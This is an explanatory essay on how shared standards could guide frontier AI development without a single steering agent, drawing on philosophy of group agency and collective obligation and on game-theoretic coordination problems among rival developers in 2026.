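# Collective standards for steering frontier AI development without a single agent

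## What a shared standard is, and why no single agent steers AI

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), a shared standard is a criterion that many separate agents each use to decide what to do and to judge what others do. Writers on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, often say that "humanity" should slow down or that "we" should choose a good future. But humanity has no institution that can act on this advice for it, and the companies that build AI are rivals in several countries. A shared standard is one thing that might still guide the long-run direction of AI under these conditions.

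### Who builds frontier AI

A frontier developer is an organization that trains the most capable AI models of the time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, as *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) points out, so lawmakers have set thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in European Union law and 10²⁶ in the laws of California and New York. In late 2026 the best-known developers are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (whose AI arm, Google DeepMind, is based in London), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, which some reports call SpaceXAI. The first four released 44 major models during the year, according to a November count in Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab, Amazon and Microsoft, also American, build their own models, as do DeepSeek and Baidu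 in China and Sarvam AI in India. Whether all of these count as frontier developers depends on the definition, and *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) describes cloud computing and chip companies entering the business, so any list will soon be out of date.

### When a group is an agent

Some groups do act as a single agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit began with what any agent needs and then asked whether a group could have it. They arrived at three conditions, which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes as necessary and jointly sufficient, and which List restates in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). An agent must have beliefs about the world, goals or preferences about what the world should be like, and the ability to act on its surroundings, using its beliefs to pursue its goals. List's example is a man who believes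 there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to get some.

List thinks a company literally belongs in the same class as the tea drinker. Economists cannot make sense of what firms do without treating them as having goals, and scholars of international relations treat states the same way. If a property is indispensable for explaining how something behaves, that is a provisional reason to believe the thing really has the property. The argument covers only groups whose behavior we need shared goals to explain. It excludes the pedestrians on a street at a given moment, because nobody explains anything by treating them as having a common mind. It also excludes villagers who cooperate to provide a public good, because each villager still makes their own decisions. A group can still qualify if its members quarrel with each other.

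Critics deny that groups have intentions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces the strongest sustained objection to Velasquez, who held that a corporation's acts always originate in its members and that people ascribe intentions to it only "as if" it had a mind. The question of who steers AI depends less on this dispute than on how a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn many people's views into one decision, and both sides can accept that companies have such structures.

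A more recent test does not refer to minds. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. They caution that an observer who is free to choose any goals can describe anything as an agent, because something indifferent between all outcomes behaves "rationally" whatever it does. Such a description makes neither false nor interesting predictions, so they attribute non-trivial agency only to things whose behaviour changes with their circumstances.

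A laboratory passes both tests. Its staff test models and report what they find, its executives and board set aims, and it can train, release or withhold a model. For instance, OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber model to security customers it had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The company had one policy, even though some employees may have thought it too tight or too loose.

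States also meet the test for agency, though more loosely. List mentions the Cold War, which scholars often model as a game between two strategic players, the United States and the Soviet Union. Jørgensen and his co-authors treat "country A wants X" as an approximation that still helps with prediction. In a recent case involving AI, CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, early access to their models, and that it lifted the block in October 2026. Rival firms had to adjust to one government's decision and then to its reversal.

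Whether an industry body counts as an agent depends on how its founders build it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. He modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers in the United States, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. By September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on something similar, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report of the proposed name. A body with its own testers, a mandate, and the power to hold back a release would meet List's conditions for agency,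 but it would be one more agent in the field, with authority only over its members.

A mere agreement between companies falls short of that. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures in September 2026. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, so each signatory, like each of List's villagers, decides for itself whether to comply. American competition law also makes it risky for them to go further. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could view an agreement among rivals to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. People in the industry also don't share one picture of the world. Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that researchers have reached no complete consensus on what the risks are or how big they are (The Irish Times, *Tech leaders outline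 AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*, 2026).

It is hard to say whether humanity as a whole is an agent. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, argues that it shows a kind of collective agency. Scientists notice an environmental danger, activists bring it to public attention, governments deliberate and write treaties, and the shared understanding then guides what people do. He cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But he calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable" because its institutions have too little control over what states do, and he treats full autonomy as a future possibility.

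List's conditions give a harsher verdict than Sandberg's. The states that joined the Montreal Protocol each decided to join, and cooperation of that sort, however successful, does not by itself create a further agent above the cooperators. Ascribing goals to the whole species runs into the triviality problem as well. An observer can say after the fact that humanity "wanted" a warmer climate, since its members' actions produced one, but as Sandberg himself remarks, nobody really desires climate change. The supposed goal is only a second description of the outcome. Humanity has a partly common stock of knowledge, few agreed aims, and no standing means of acting on them. (Whether it can bear obligations anyway is a separate question.)

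### Two pictures in which one agent steers

Despite this, people often picture humanity choosing its future the way a person chooses a career. The most careful version comes from the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which threaten extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In a passage that Sandberg reproduces, Ord looks at humanity "as a group agent, comprising all of us over all time". He uses the term civilisational virtues and vices for the lasting strengths and weaknesses in humanity's ability to flourish. The virtues include patience and prudence.

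Ord's treatment of humanity as a group agent is best read as a device. Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, grants that humanity "is not a coherent agent", that people disagree deeply and compete constantly, and that they struggle to act together even when they obviously must. He writes that the purpose of the perspective is to ask what people could accomplish by acting together and what responsibilities they bear collectively. *The Precipice* lists coordination among the things humanity lacks, in lines that *Ord on the precipice that faces us* quotes. Ord lets readers choose whether to give humanity's virtues fundamental moral significance or treat them "simply as a useful way of diagnosing important weakness in our character".

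Ord treats humanity as a single agent, comparing it, some 200,000 years into the million or so that a typical species lasts, to an adolescent whose strength has outrun its judgement. The comparison makes a long future vivid in a way that a table of risks does not, but his defence of treating humanity as an agent is weaker. He replies that all collective agents are disunited, yet people still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. That is true, but a company is an agent because a procedure settles what it does when its members disagree, and humanity has no such procedure.

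The gap matters in practice once the device becomes a strategy. In a 2019 talk on the book, Ord set out a "grand strategy for humanity" and said that humanity's future is "almost entirely within humanity's control". His risk estimates support one reading of this, that human action will decide the outcome. He puts natural risks at about one in 10,000 per century, and the emerging risks that people create at roughly one in six over the coming century. But it does not follow that anyone controls the outcome, just as no single driver can end a traffic jam even though drivers cause it. Ord also asked in the talk what part each of us should play. To answer that, somebody has to translate a strategy for the whole species into something an individual company or government can use.

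People who find it too vague to say that humanity steers AI sometimes name a single company instead. In this view, one company gets far enough ahead that its choices determine how AI develops for everyone, so the task is to make sure the right company wins and behaves well. In the extreme case, the winner becomes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top of the world order.

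In late 2026, no single developer appears to be far enough ahead to steer AI alone. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, and PYMNTS wrote that "the frontier changed hands again". By Amar Ujala's count, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released twelve models between them in the six weeks to 18 November. The index covers only available models, so some company could still have a much stronger one in house. But the leading laboratories have also described a pressure that a company able to steer development alone would not feel. In July they signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

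Governments have not filled the role either. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down together, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, and subscribers to the companies' products sued them on competition grounds. The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* objected that a global framework without China "is not quite global". The American government can bind American companies, but the same means would not work on Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Baidu. One laboratory might someday gain a large enough technical lead to steer AI alone, but none has yet, and advice that assumes otherwise gives the other developers nothing to do.

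### What a standard can do without a driver in charge

Road traffic shows how order can arise without anyone directing it. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, they pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but collide if one keeps left and the other right. Once each expects the other to keep left, neither has a reason to do otherwise. Thousands of strangers can share a city's roads on this basis. A legislature may have written the rule down and the police may punish occasional offenders, but neither tells drivers when to turn, and the drivers never form a group with its own beliefs and aims.

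A shared standard differs from both a plan and a law, although a legislature can enact one. A plan assigns steps to particular members of a group, and somebody has to draw it up and revise it when things go wrong. Ord's grand strategy is a plan for which no planner exists. A law comes from an authority and applies within that authority's reach, whether or not the people there accept it. Legal compute thresholds for frontier models can therefore differ by jurisdiction: a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations exceeds the EU's threshold but not California's. A developer can apply a shared standard in both jurisdictions, and in places with no law on the subject.

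A shared standard differs more subtly from a convention. People follow a convention because others do, and a different one would have worked as well, as with driving on the left or the right. A standard for AI may also need people to expect each other to follow it, but there can be reasons to follow it that don't depend on what others do. For example, a laboratory has reason to keep a model that can break into computer systems away from the open internet even if no rival takes the same care.

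A shared standard can do any of three jobs. It can rank outcomes, so that people can say which of two futures is better. It can guide each agent's choice. And it can let agents coordinate, by giving them all the same test to apply and a way to predict what the others will do. Proposals often do only one of these jobs, though their authors hope for all three.

Developers can agree on how to rank possible futures and still not know what to do. Suppose every developer agrees that a future in which people keep control of AI is better than one in which they lose it. A company in third place cannot decide from this ranking alone whether to delay a release when its rivals will not delay theirs, because the ranking compares whole futures and the company controls only its own release.

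The open letter that about 400 scientists published in October 2026 does the other two jobs well. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called on every organisation that develops or tests models capable of cyberattack to adopt strict containment at once, and said that frontier models should start out physically cut off from external networks. A single laboratory can act on that immediately. They also proposed an international body to set common containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, which would help each developer see how the others were doing. The proposals do not address which long-run future to prefer.

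Companies can also agree on a shared measure without agreeing on how to act on it. Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged AI companies in November to adopt one statistical measure of how well a model predicts its data. They would use it as a common gauge for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable systems improve without stopping development. The account is brief and needs some caution. If it is right, the measure would let companies compare their positions, but they would still have to agree on a limit.

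The traffic comparison fails in two ways. A driver gains nothing by switching to the wrong side of the road, but a developer that keeps going while others slow down may gain a great deal, so mutual expectation has to counter an incentive to defect that drivers don't have. The larger difference is that a highway code prevents collisions and leaves each driver to decide where to go, while developers are helping to shape a future that everyone will have to live in. If they all kept to identical safeguards, they might avoid accidents and still bring about a world that few people would have chosen. A standard meant to guide the long-run direction of AI therefore needs some account of which directions are better.

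## Deciding whom the standard binds

Statements about AI often begin with "humanity ought to" or "we must". Anyone who wants to turn such a sentence into a shared standard has to say whose conduct it governs, and some philosophers think that, as it stands, it governs nobody's. Bill Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), calls their argument the agency objection. He was thinking of people's basic needs, but the argument carries over to AI:

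1. Only agents can have obligations.
2. Humanity is not an agent.
3. So humanity has no obligation to steer AI well, and the sentence "humanity ought to steer AI well" binds nobody.

Wringe accepts that humanity is not an agent. He attacks the claim that only agents can have obligations.

Wringe's reason for caring is clearest in a later paper, *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations* (2014), which imagines someone starving in a drought-stricken part of a failed state. Her neighbours are as badly off as she is, and the state cannot reach her. If she has a right to food, somebody must have the matching obligation, and Wringe proposes humanity as the "obligation-bearer of last resort". AI raises a similar problem. If people have a right not to be exposed to AI that nobody controls, no single developer or government can secure that right, because none controls the others.

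### Bearers and addressees

One defence of the objection appeals to the principle that "ought implies can". Nobody has an obligation to do the impossible, and only agents can do things. Wringe replies that the principle requires at most a potential agent. A man with no money in his pocket still has to repay a loan if he can go to the bank and get some. In the same way, a group that could organise itself can do whatever it would be able to do once organised. The sceptic now has to show that humanity could never organise itself, which is much harder than showing that it hasn't yet. (Wringe leaves open whether it would be a good thing if it did.)

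Individuals can organise a group that is not yet an agent, as they do when they found a company. The sceptic might answer that organising is itself an action, so a group that is not an agent cannot do it, but that would mean no group agent could ever have come into existence.

The other defence starts from the idea that a claim about obligation needs an audience, someone whose behaviour or attitudes might change if they accepted it. Wringe accepts this but distinguishes the bearer of an obligation, on whom it falls, from the addressee, who has to take account of it when deciding what to do. Usually they are the same, but small children at a theatre ought not to make a lot of noise, and the addressees of that obligation are their parents. The parents' own duty is to see that the children keep the noise down, and to do something if they don't.

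Wringe's main example is Germany in 1945. One might think that the German people had a collective responsibility to hold members of the Nazi regime legally liable for acts that were illegal at the time. After the Allied victory, no collective agent existed that could do this, and no individual German could either, since holding someone legally liable takes a working legal system. Wringe suggests that individuals had a related obligation to organise themselves so that a state with just courts could form and prosecute. He adds that this may have been only a *pro tanto* obligation, meaning one that other duties can outweigh.

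An engineer at an AI company is in a similar position. She cannot limit the pace of AI development across the world, but she may have a duty to help build something that can. In the 2014 paper, Wringe states the general principle that when a collective has a stringent obligation its members are unlikely to meet spontaneously, each member must do what they can to promote forms of organisation that would meet it. An obligation is stringent, in his sense, if failing to meet it would violate many people's basic rights. An obligation to prevent a catastrophe from AI would qualify, but an obligation to choose the best of several decent futures might not, so his argument supports the protective part of a standard for AI more than its long-run aims.

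Wringe concedes that his account can leave people unsure which of them has to do what. He replies that such uncertainty is common in moral life, and that being unsure what your duty is differs from having a duty with no definite content. That seems right, but someone drafting a standard has to settle who must do what, which the theory leaves unresolved.

### Can everyone act together?

In *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* (2013), Anne Schwenkenbecher says she thinks the theatre example is flawed. Parents can teach their children to be considerate, but she holds that nobody can have a duty that someone else do something. She also accuses Wringe of confusing the group's duty to fix the problem with the members' duties to contribute. Wringe answered in 2014 that the duties are distinct and that the group's duty grounds the members' duties, meaning that it explains why they have them.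 This answers the charge of confusion, but not another objection that Schwenkenbecher raises.

Schwenkenbecher imagines five strangers who come upon a car crash. None of them could save the driver alone, so two secure the site, one calls the police and an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. The five have no rules or decision procedure, so they are not a group agent, yet it would be odd to say that nobody had a duty to save the driver. Schwenkenbecher says that they held the duty jointly, much as two people dance together. People can hold a duty this way only if they can act jointly, which requires that they can form a common goal and that each has grounds for believing the others will do their part. The world's population cannot do this, so it has no joint duty to end poverty or stop climate change. She describes this as an empirical point rather than a conceptual one,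 and she allows that smaller groups within humanity may hold such duties.

Frontier AI developers are much more like the five strangers than like the world's population. There are few of them, they know who the others are, and three have begun work on a common standards body. A standard addressed to developers could therefore bind them even if Schwenkenbecher is right about humanity.

The dispute about humanity is over what "can" means. In *What 'We'?*, Holly Lawford-Smith (2015) ties it to agency. She argues that we judge whether someone can do a thing by asking whether they would be likely to succeed if they tried, and that it is hard to say what trying would be for an unorganised group. Wringe replies in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* that several people can lift a rock that none of them could lift alone, whether or not they form an agent. He calls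 this the "can" of plural agency.

His test case is a sinking boat close to land. Only some of the passengers can swim. The crew could bring the boat in if all the swimmers got off, but there is no time to hold a meeting. It seems the swimmers ought to jump. If they stay put and the others drown, they can't excuse themselves by saying that the passengers were not an agent and so could not have saved anyone.

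Wringe takes a harder case, the German army in 1940, from Lawford-Smith's earlier work. She holds that the soldiers could not have mounted a coup against Hitler, because they reasonably distrusted one another and had no way to coordinate. Wringe answers that they would have stopped him if each had tried in the right way, so in the plural sense they could have. He grants that fear and the risk of betrayal might still explain why they had no obligation to try. Rival laboratories resemble the soldiers more than the swimmers, since a company that moves first may find that no others follow.

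Wringe also rejects Felix Pinkert's proposal that a group can do something only if its members hold suitable beliefs about the steps that would achieve it. But rescuers might save a whole crew one person at a time, seeing at each stage only how to reach the next. Pinkert's condition would also let people reduce a group's obligations by spreading pessimism. An executive who convinced every rival that coordination was hopeless would release them and himself from the obligation. This is a good reason not to count pessimism as inability, especially when the pessimist's company would profit from carrying on.

 

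Stephanie Collins (2022), in *Abilities and Obligations*, challenges the step from "humanity could" to "humanity ought to". She accepts that groups that are not agents have abilities, but denies that large ones such as "humanity" can bear obligations, because an obligation has to be able to guide action. The boat case works because each swimmer can see what to do, but eight billion people looking at AI development cannot. Wringe can answer that the guidance is addressed to the group's members, but then his position differs little in practice from that of his critics.

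### Duties to organise

Lawford-Smith calls claims about the obligations of unorganised groups "impotent", because they demand action from something that cannot act. She allows two exceptions, where "we should" means "each of us should". In the first, success depends on every person, as when a supermarket will ban plastic bags only if no customer complains. In the second, every contribution does some good, as with donations for malaria nets. Careful containment of dangerous models fits the second exception, because it helps even if only one laboratory does it. Slowing the whole frontier does not fit, since one company's pause may achieve little if the rest carry on.

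Her example for such cases is a broken-down car that takes three friends to push. Two of them dislike the driver and sit down by the road. The third has no duty to push alone, which would be useless, but she has a conditional duty to push if the others do or signal that they will.

People in her position also have what Lawford-Smith, following Collins, calls duties to collectivise. They should signal that they are willing to cooperate if others are, persuade the reluctant, and start the joint effort once enough people have signalled. The group they create then bears the obligation to deal with the problem. Lawford-Smith notes that she and Wringe recommend much the same conduct. He derives the duty to organise from an obligation humanity already has, while she derives it from the good an organised group could do. She accepts that if nobody organises and disaster follows, she cannot call the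 suffering avoidable, because no agent had it under control, and can only fault individuals for failing to organise.

Collins, in *Group Duties* (2019), sorts groups by how they are held together, as Gendreau (2020) explains in a review of the book. People walking down a street are a "combination", with no common goal or decision procedure. Everyone in the world who wants lower greenhouse gas emissions forms a "coalition", with a common goal but no procedure. A state is a "collective", and so are friends who decide together on a weekend outing, because their members are united under a procedure that can respond to moral concerns. Collins holds that only collectives have duties as groups. According to Björnsson's summary in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, she thinks that when people ascribe a duty to any other group, we should understand them as ascribing "coordination duties"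 to each member. If no other group is better placed to help, each member must respond to what the others do, aiming to produce the outcome or form a collective.

Under this scheme, frontier developers are at most a coalition, and only if they share the goal of keeping AI under control. In *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, Schwenkenbecher prefers to start from what people know rather than the type of group they belong to. This approach suits AI better because it is unclear whether OpenAI and DeepSeek share a goal, but each can learn something about what the other intends.

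### A laboratory, a ministry and an engineer

A laboratory is a group agent, so it can have duties on all four accounts. On Schwenkenbecher's view, it should contribute its share to a joint effort until it has reason to believe that too few others will, and it should try to persuade them before reaching that conclusion. She also warns of deadlock. If three companies each promise "I will if you will", none of them has to act. She adopts the philosopher Robert Goodin's remedy, which is for each to add a second promise, "I will (if you will if I will)". A rival's conditional promise is then enough to require the others to act.

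Lawford-Smith would have the laboratory announce the conditions under which it would slow down, and then slow down when they are met. Collins would have it adjust to what its rivals do and work towards forming a body with a decision procedure. Wringe's global collective consists of people, so his advice applies to the laboratory indirectly, through its directors and staff. He would ask the most of those with the most power to organise.

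The laboratory may argue that competition law stops it from agreeing to anything with rivals. In Wringe's example, someone locked in a bathroom has an excuse for missing a demonstration, unless the door is so flimsy that she could easily knock it down. An agreement to slow down does carry a real legal risk, which a government can remove but a single company cannot.

A ministry can therefore say which talks the law permits and call the companies together. Schwenkenbecher holds that those best able to start joint action have the most stringent duties to start it, and Lawford-Smith would want the ministry to act as the trigger once companies have signalled. Collins holds that officials must use their roles within the government's own procedure. Wringe adds that people should support existing institutions that can do the job. A ministry with a competent testing body should therefore strengthen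 it before founding a rival. Wringe denies that this makes his view unduly conservative, since the principle does not apply to institutions that cannot do the job.

None of the four would ask a single engineer to control the pace of frontier AI development. Collins would look first to her role. If her work includes safety tests, she should get a bad result to the people who decide on release. Lawford-Smith would ask her to signal and persuade, and Wringe would ask her to promote better organisation as far as she can, which may not be far. Schwenkenbecher holds that none of these duties can extend to ensuring that her company decides well, because no individual member controls what a group decides.

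The accounts differ on what happens when organising fails. Suppose every rival convincingly and permanently refuses to take part. On Schwenkenbecher's account, a laboratory no longer has a duty to do its share of the joint effort, although it may still have to pursue the next best outcome alone. On Wringe's account, humanity's obligation remains, and so does a weak duty to organise, which other duties can easily outweigh. A standard modelled on his view would require companies to reconsider organising from time to time.

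### Why voting is not enough

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, do organise, and form a body to vet one another's models. They agree to hold a release if, and only if, the model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. Then they vote on a model:

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are its safeguards inadequate? | Hold the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
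| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The body's majority judgements conflict even though each developer's own judgements are consistent. The body votes two to one that the model is dangerous, two to one that the safeguards are inadequate, and two to one against the hold that its own rule requires in that case. A body that decides each question by majority vote can reach judgements that no rational agent could act on. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it is central to List and Pettit's work on group agency.

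The founders can fix this by choosing a voting procedure. If the body votes only on the two conditions and then applies the rule to the results, it holds the release even though B and C both think it should go ahead. If the body votes only on whether to hold, it releases the model but has no shared finding about danger to apply to the next one. Because the same three opinions lead to opposite decisions, the founders partly determine the outcome when they choose the procedure.

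Voting on the conditions also rewards dishonesty. B believes the model is dangerous but wants it released. B can flip the majority on that question and defeat the hold by voting "not dangerous".

A duty to organise is therefore more demanding than it sounds. Schwenkenbecher observes that a group's aims and attitudes may differ from those of its members. A developer that joins a vetting body has to accept in advance some decisions it would have voted against, and it needs to know what it is accepting. Gendreau asks how much members must know about a procedure before they count as committed to it, and imagines a well-meaning leader who secretly decides by rolling dice. A company that joined without asking which questions the body votes on would know almost as little as the members of that leader's group.

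### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,171 signatories. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman), along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Many others are ordinary researchers and engineers. The signatories are individuals, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity, so the statement is not a commitment by the companies.

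They warn that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that society may need "the option to buy time", but that the tools for pacing the whole frontier do not exist. They ask only that the United States government "support" international work on the technical means and institutions needed to pace automated AI research, and do not ask anyone to slow down now.

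The signatories address their request to the United States government, which is far better than saying "humanity ought to", because the government is an agent that can do what they ask. The request resembles the duty that Wringe ascribed to Germans in 1945, which was to first build an institution that could then do what no individual could. But the word "support" is vague. The signatories name no department, budget or date, so an official could claim to have complied by sending an observer to a conference. They also ask nothing of their own employers. Schulman noticed this omission and wrote in his comment that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

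Whether signing fulfils a duty to organise depends on who signs. Lawford-Smith says people can signal willingness by adding their names to an online coordination forum, and she counts the ease of doing so as an advantage because it leaves them few excuses not to. Schulman gives a similar reason for signing, which is that the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. A researcher at one company can now see that people at rival companies share her worry, and they can see that she knows it. But she can't see what any of them would do about it, since the signatories direct their request to a government and none of them offers to slow down if the others do.

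Signing and then arguing the case at work may be most of what an engineer with no say over releases can do. Amodei and Pachocki can do much more, since they can propose terms to other companies and assign staff to work them out. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing by September does more to fulfil the duty to collectivise than any number of signatures. Even that may not succeed. Lawford-Smith concedes that everyone might fulfil this duty and still fail to form a group that acts, particularly if they start with little structure.

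### Agreement without instructions

One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally and that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Many people in the industry could endorse that sentence, but it would make a poor standard. As Wringe remarks in *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions And Pluralism*, "we" can do nothing unless some "I" does something. A laboratory can agree with Gao and wait for governments because it cannot bind its rivals, a ministry can wait for an international body because it cannot bind foreign companies, and an engineer can wait for her executives. Each is right about the limits of their own power and none breaches the standard, so development continues as before.

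A drafter can keep Gao's aim and assign duties to specific parties, even before anyone has settled the rules for pacing. The standard could require each company that trains frontier models to name a negotiator by a fixed date and publish the terms on which it would accept a common decision procedure. It could require the ministry to state in writing which talks competition law allows, and to convene the companies once three of them have published terms. It could require the engineer to report, through a named channel, any evidence that her employer is ignoring its own terms. All three would then know what they had to do, and an outsider could tell whether a company or ministry had done it. A company could still publish terms so demanding that no rival would accept them, so the drafter would also have to define a serious offer.

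## Deciding what one developer should do when others may not comply

Developers can all want the same future and still fail to bring it about. Suppose that two companies, A and B, have each nearly finished a powerful model, and that both care only about what is best for the world. If both hold back, they can finish their safeguards together. If both release, people can at least use each model to defend against misuse of the other. If only one releases, the joint work on safeguards collapses and the defenders have no second model. On a scale where higher is better, the results for the world are:

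| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10 | 0 |
| A releases | 0 | 6 |

Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game. Unlike rivals who each gain by defecting, A and B have no conflict of interest, and clearly both should hold back. But if A expects B to release, A should release too, because 6 is better than 0, and the same goes for B. Once both have released, neither could have done better by changing only its own choice.

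Neither company knows what the other will do. If p is the probability that B holds back, A can expect 10p from holding back and 6(1 − p) from releasing, so holding back is better only if p is greater than 0.375. If A thinks p is 0.3, it can expect 3 from holding back and 4.2 from releasing, so it should release, even though it would much prefer that both hold back. B makes the same calculation, so to estimate p, A has to guess how likely B thinks A is to hold back.

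The threshold depends on the numbers. *Team Reasoning* gives a version with results of 2, 1 and 0, where it falls to one-third. In the earlier example, if a mismatch between A and B were worth 4 instead of 0, A would need only a 25% chance that B will hold back. If it were worth more than 6, A should hold back whatever B does, which is probably the case for careful containment of a dangerous model. Expectations about rivals matter most when holding back alone is worse than releasing together.

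### Why good intentions are not enough

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan used the same numbers for two imaginary agents, Whiff and Poof, who each decide whether to push a button. He was criticizing act-utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences in the circumstances. Both companies satisfy this principle if they both hold back, but they also satisfy it if they both release, even though the world then gets 6 instead of 10.

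J. L. Mackie argued that rational, well-meaning agents who know each other to be so will choose the best combination, which here would mean that both companies hold back. Regan agrees that the right choice is obvious in some sense, but he finds nothing in act-utilitarianism that makes it so. If B releases, for whatever reason, the principle requires A to release as well.

Signing an agreement does not solve the problem either. If A and B promise to hold back and then both release, each has still made the best response to the other's action. Regan observes that people often keep an agreement only because they expect the others to keep it, so an agreement already relies on the cooperation it is supposed to produce.

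Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a test for whether a theory is directly collectively self-defeating. In the definition that Adams (1989) quotes, a theory is self-defeating in this way when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, they will achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had. Pure self-interest fails this test in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by defecting whatever the other does. Act-utilitarianism passes it in the Hi-Lo game, because the only outcomes in which neither company satisfies the principle are the mismatches, which are worth 0. A standard can therefore pass Parfit's test even if everyone who follows it ends up at the worse of the two matching outcomes, worth 6.

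Parfit treated the test as a constraint on any plausible moral theory. *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating* (2024) argues, against him, that morality sometimes fails it. A true morality may not need to guarantee good results for groups, but failing the test would be a serious fault in a shared standard, because people adopt such a standard in order to do better together.

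Parfit's advice to look at what one's own choice would change also applies to a developer whose rival has defected. He imagines a flooded mine in which four people can save a hundred miners by standing on a platform to raise a lift. If a fifth person is ready to step in, one of the four should leave and save ten people elsewhere. If nobody can step in, all four should stay, even if one of them could save fifty people by leaving. Each rescuer would be wrong to claim a quarter of the hundred lives and compare that share with the number they could save elsewhere. Likewise, a developer should ask whether its restraint still helps once a rival has released. With only two companies it does not, so A should release. In a larger group, restraint by the remaining developers may still be enough to help.

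This could let developers off too easily. Suppose two companies each release a model that would have caused the same disaster on its own. Each can say that its release changed nothing. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no extra harm itself, as when two people shoot a victim whom either bullet would have killed. A's choice to follow B's release in the Hi-Lo game differs from the shooting, even though the two releases together leave the world at 6 when it could have had 10. A raises the result from 0 to 6, whereas neither gunman improves anything by firing. Parfit says only that an act in a harmful set *may* be wrong, which leaves room for this distinction.

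### Finding out who will cooperate

Another remedy is for everyone to do whatever would be best if everyone did it. Two companies that follow this rule both hold back and get 10. But a company that follows it alone also holds back, and gets 0. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) argues that rule-based and collective theories generally fail in this way when only one person satisfies them.

Regan wanted a theory that is adaptable, meaning that the people who satisfy it, whoever and however many they are, are sure to produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. He proved that no theory can be adaptable if it only tells agents which acts to perform. The Hi-Lo game shows why. If B is going to release, an adaptable theory must require A to release, because otherwise the result is 0. For the same reason, it must require B to release if A is going to. But then two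 companies that both release have both satisfied the theory, and they end up with 6, which is not the best they could do together.

His solution, co-operative utilitarianism, also governs how agents reach their decisions. Each developer should:

1. Be ready to do its part in a joint effort.
2. Work out which others are willing, understand the situation and can recognise who else is willing.
3. Work out what the rest will do.
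4. Find the best plan for the willing group in light of that.
5. Do its part in the plan.

If A and B are both willing and recognise this about each other, they hold back. If B is unwilling, A is a willing group of one and does best to release. Larger groups have more options. Suppose one of five developers defects, and the other four would achieve 7 by all holding back or 5 by all releasing. They should keep holding back, but if the figures were reversed, they should release. In both cases the four respond to the defector as a group, without any of them treating the other three's choices as fixed.

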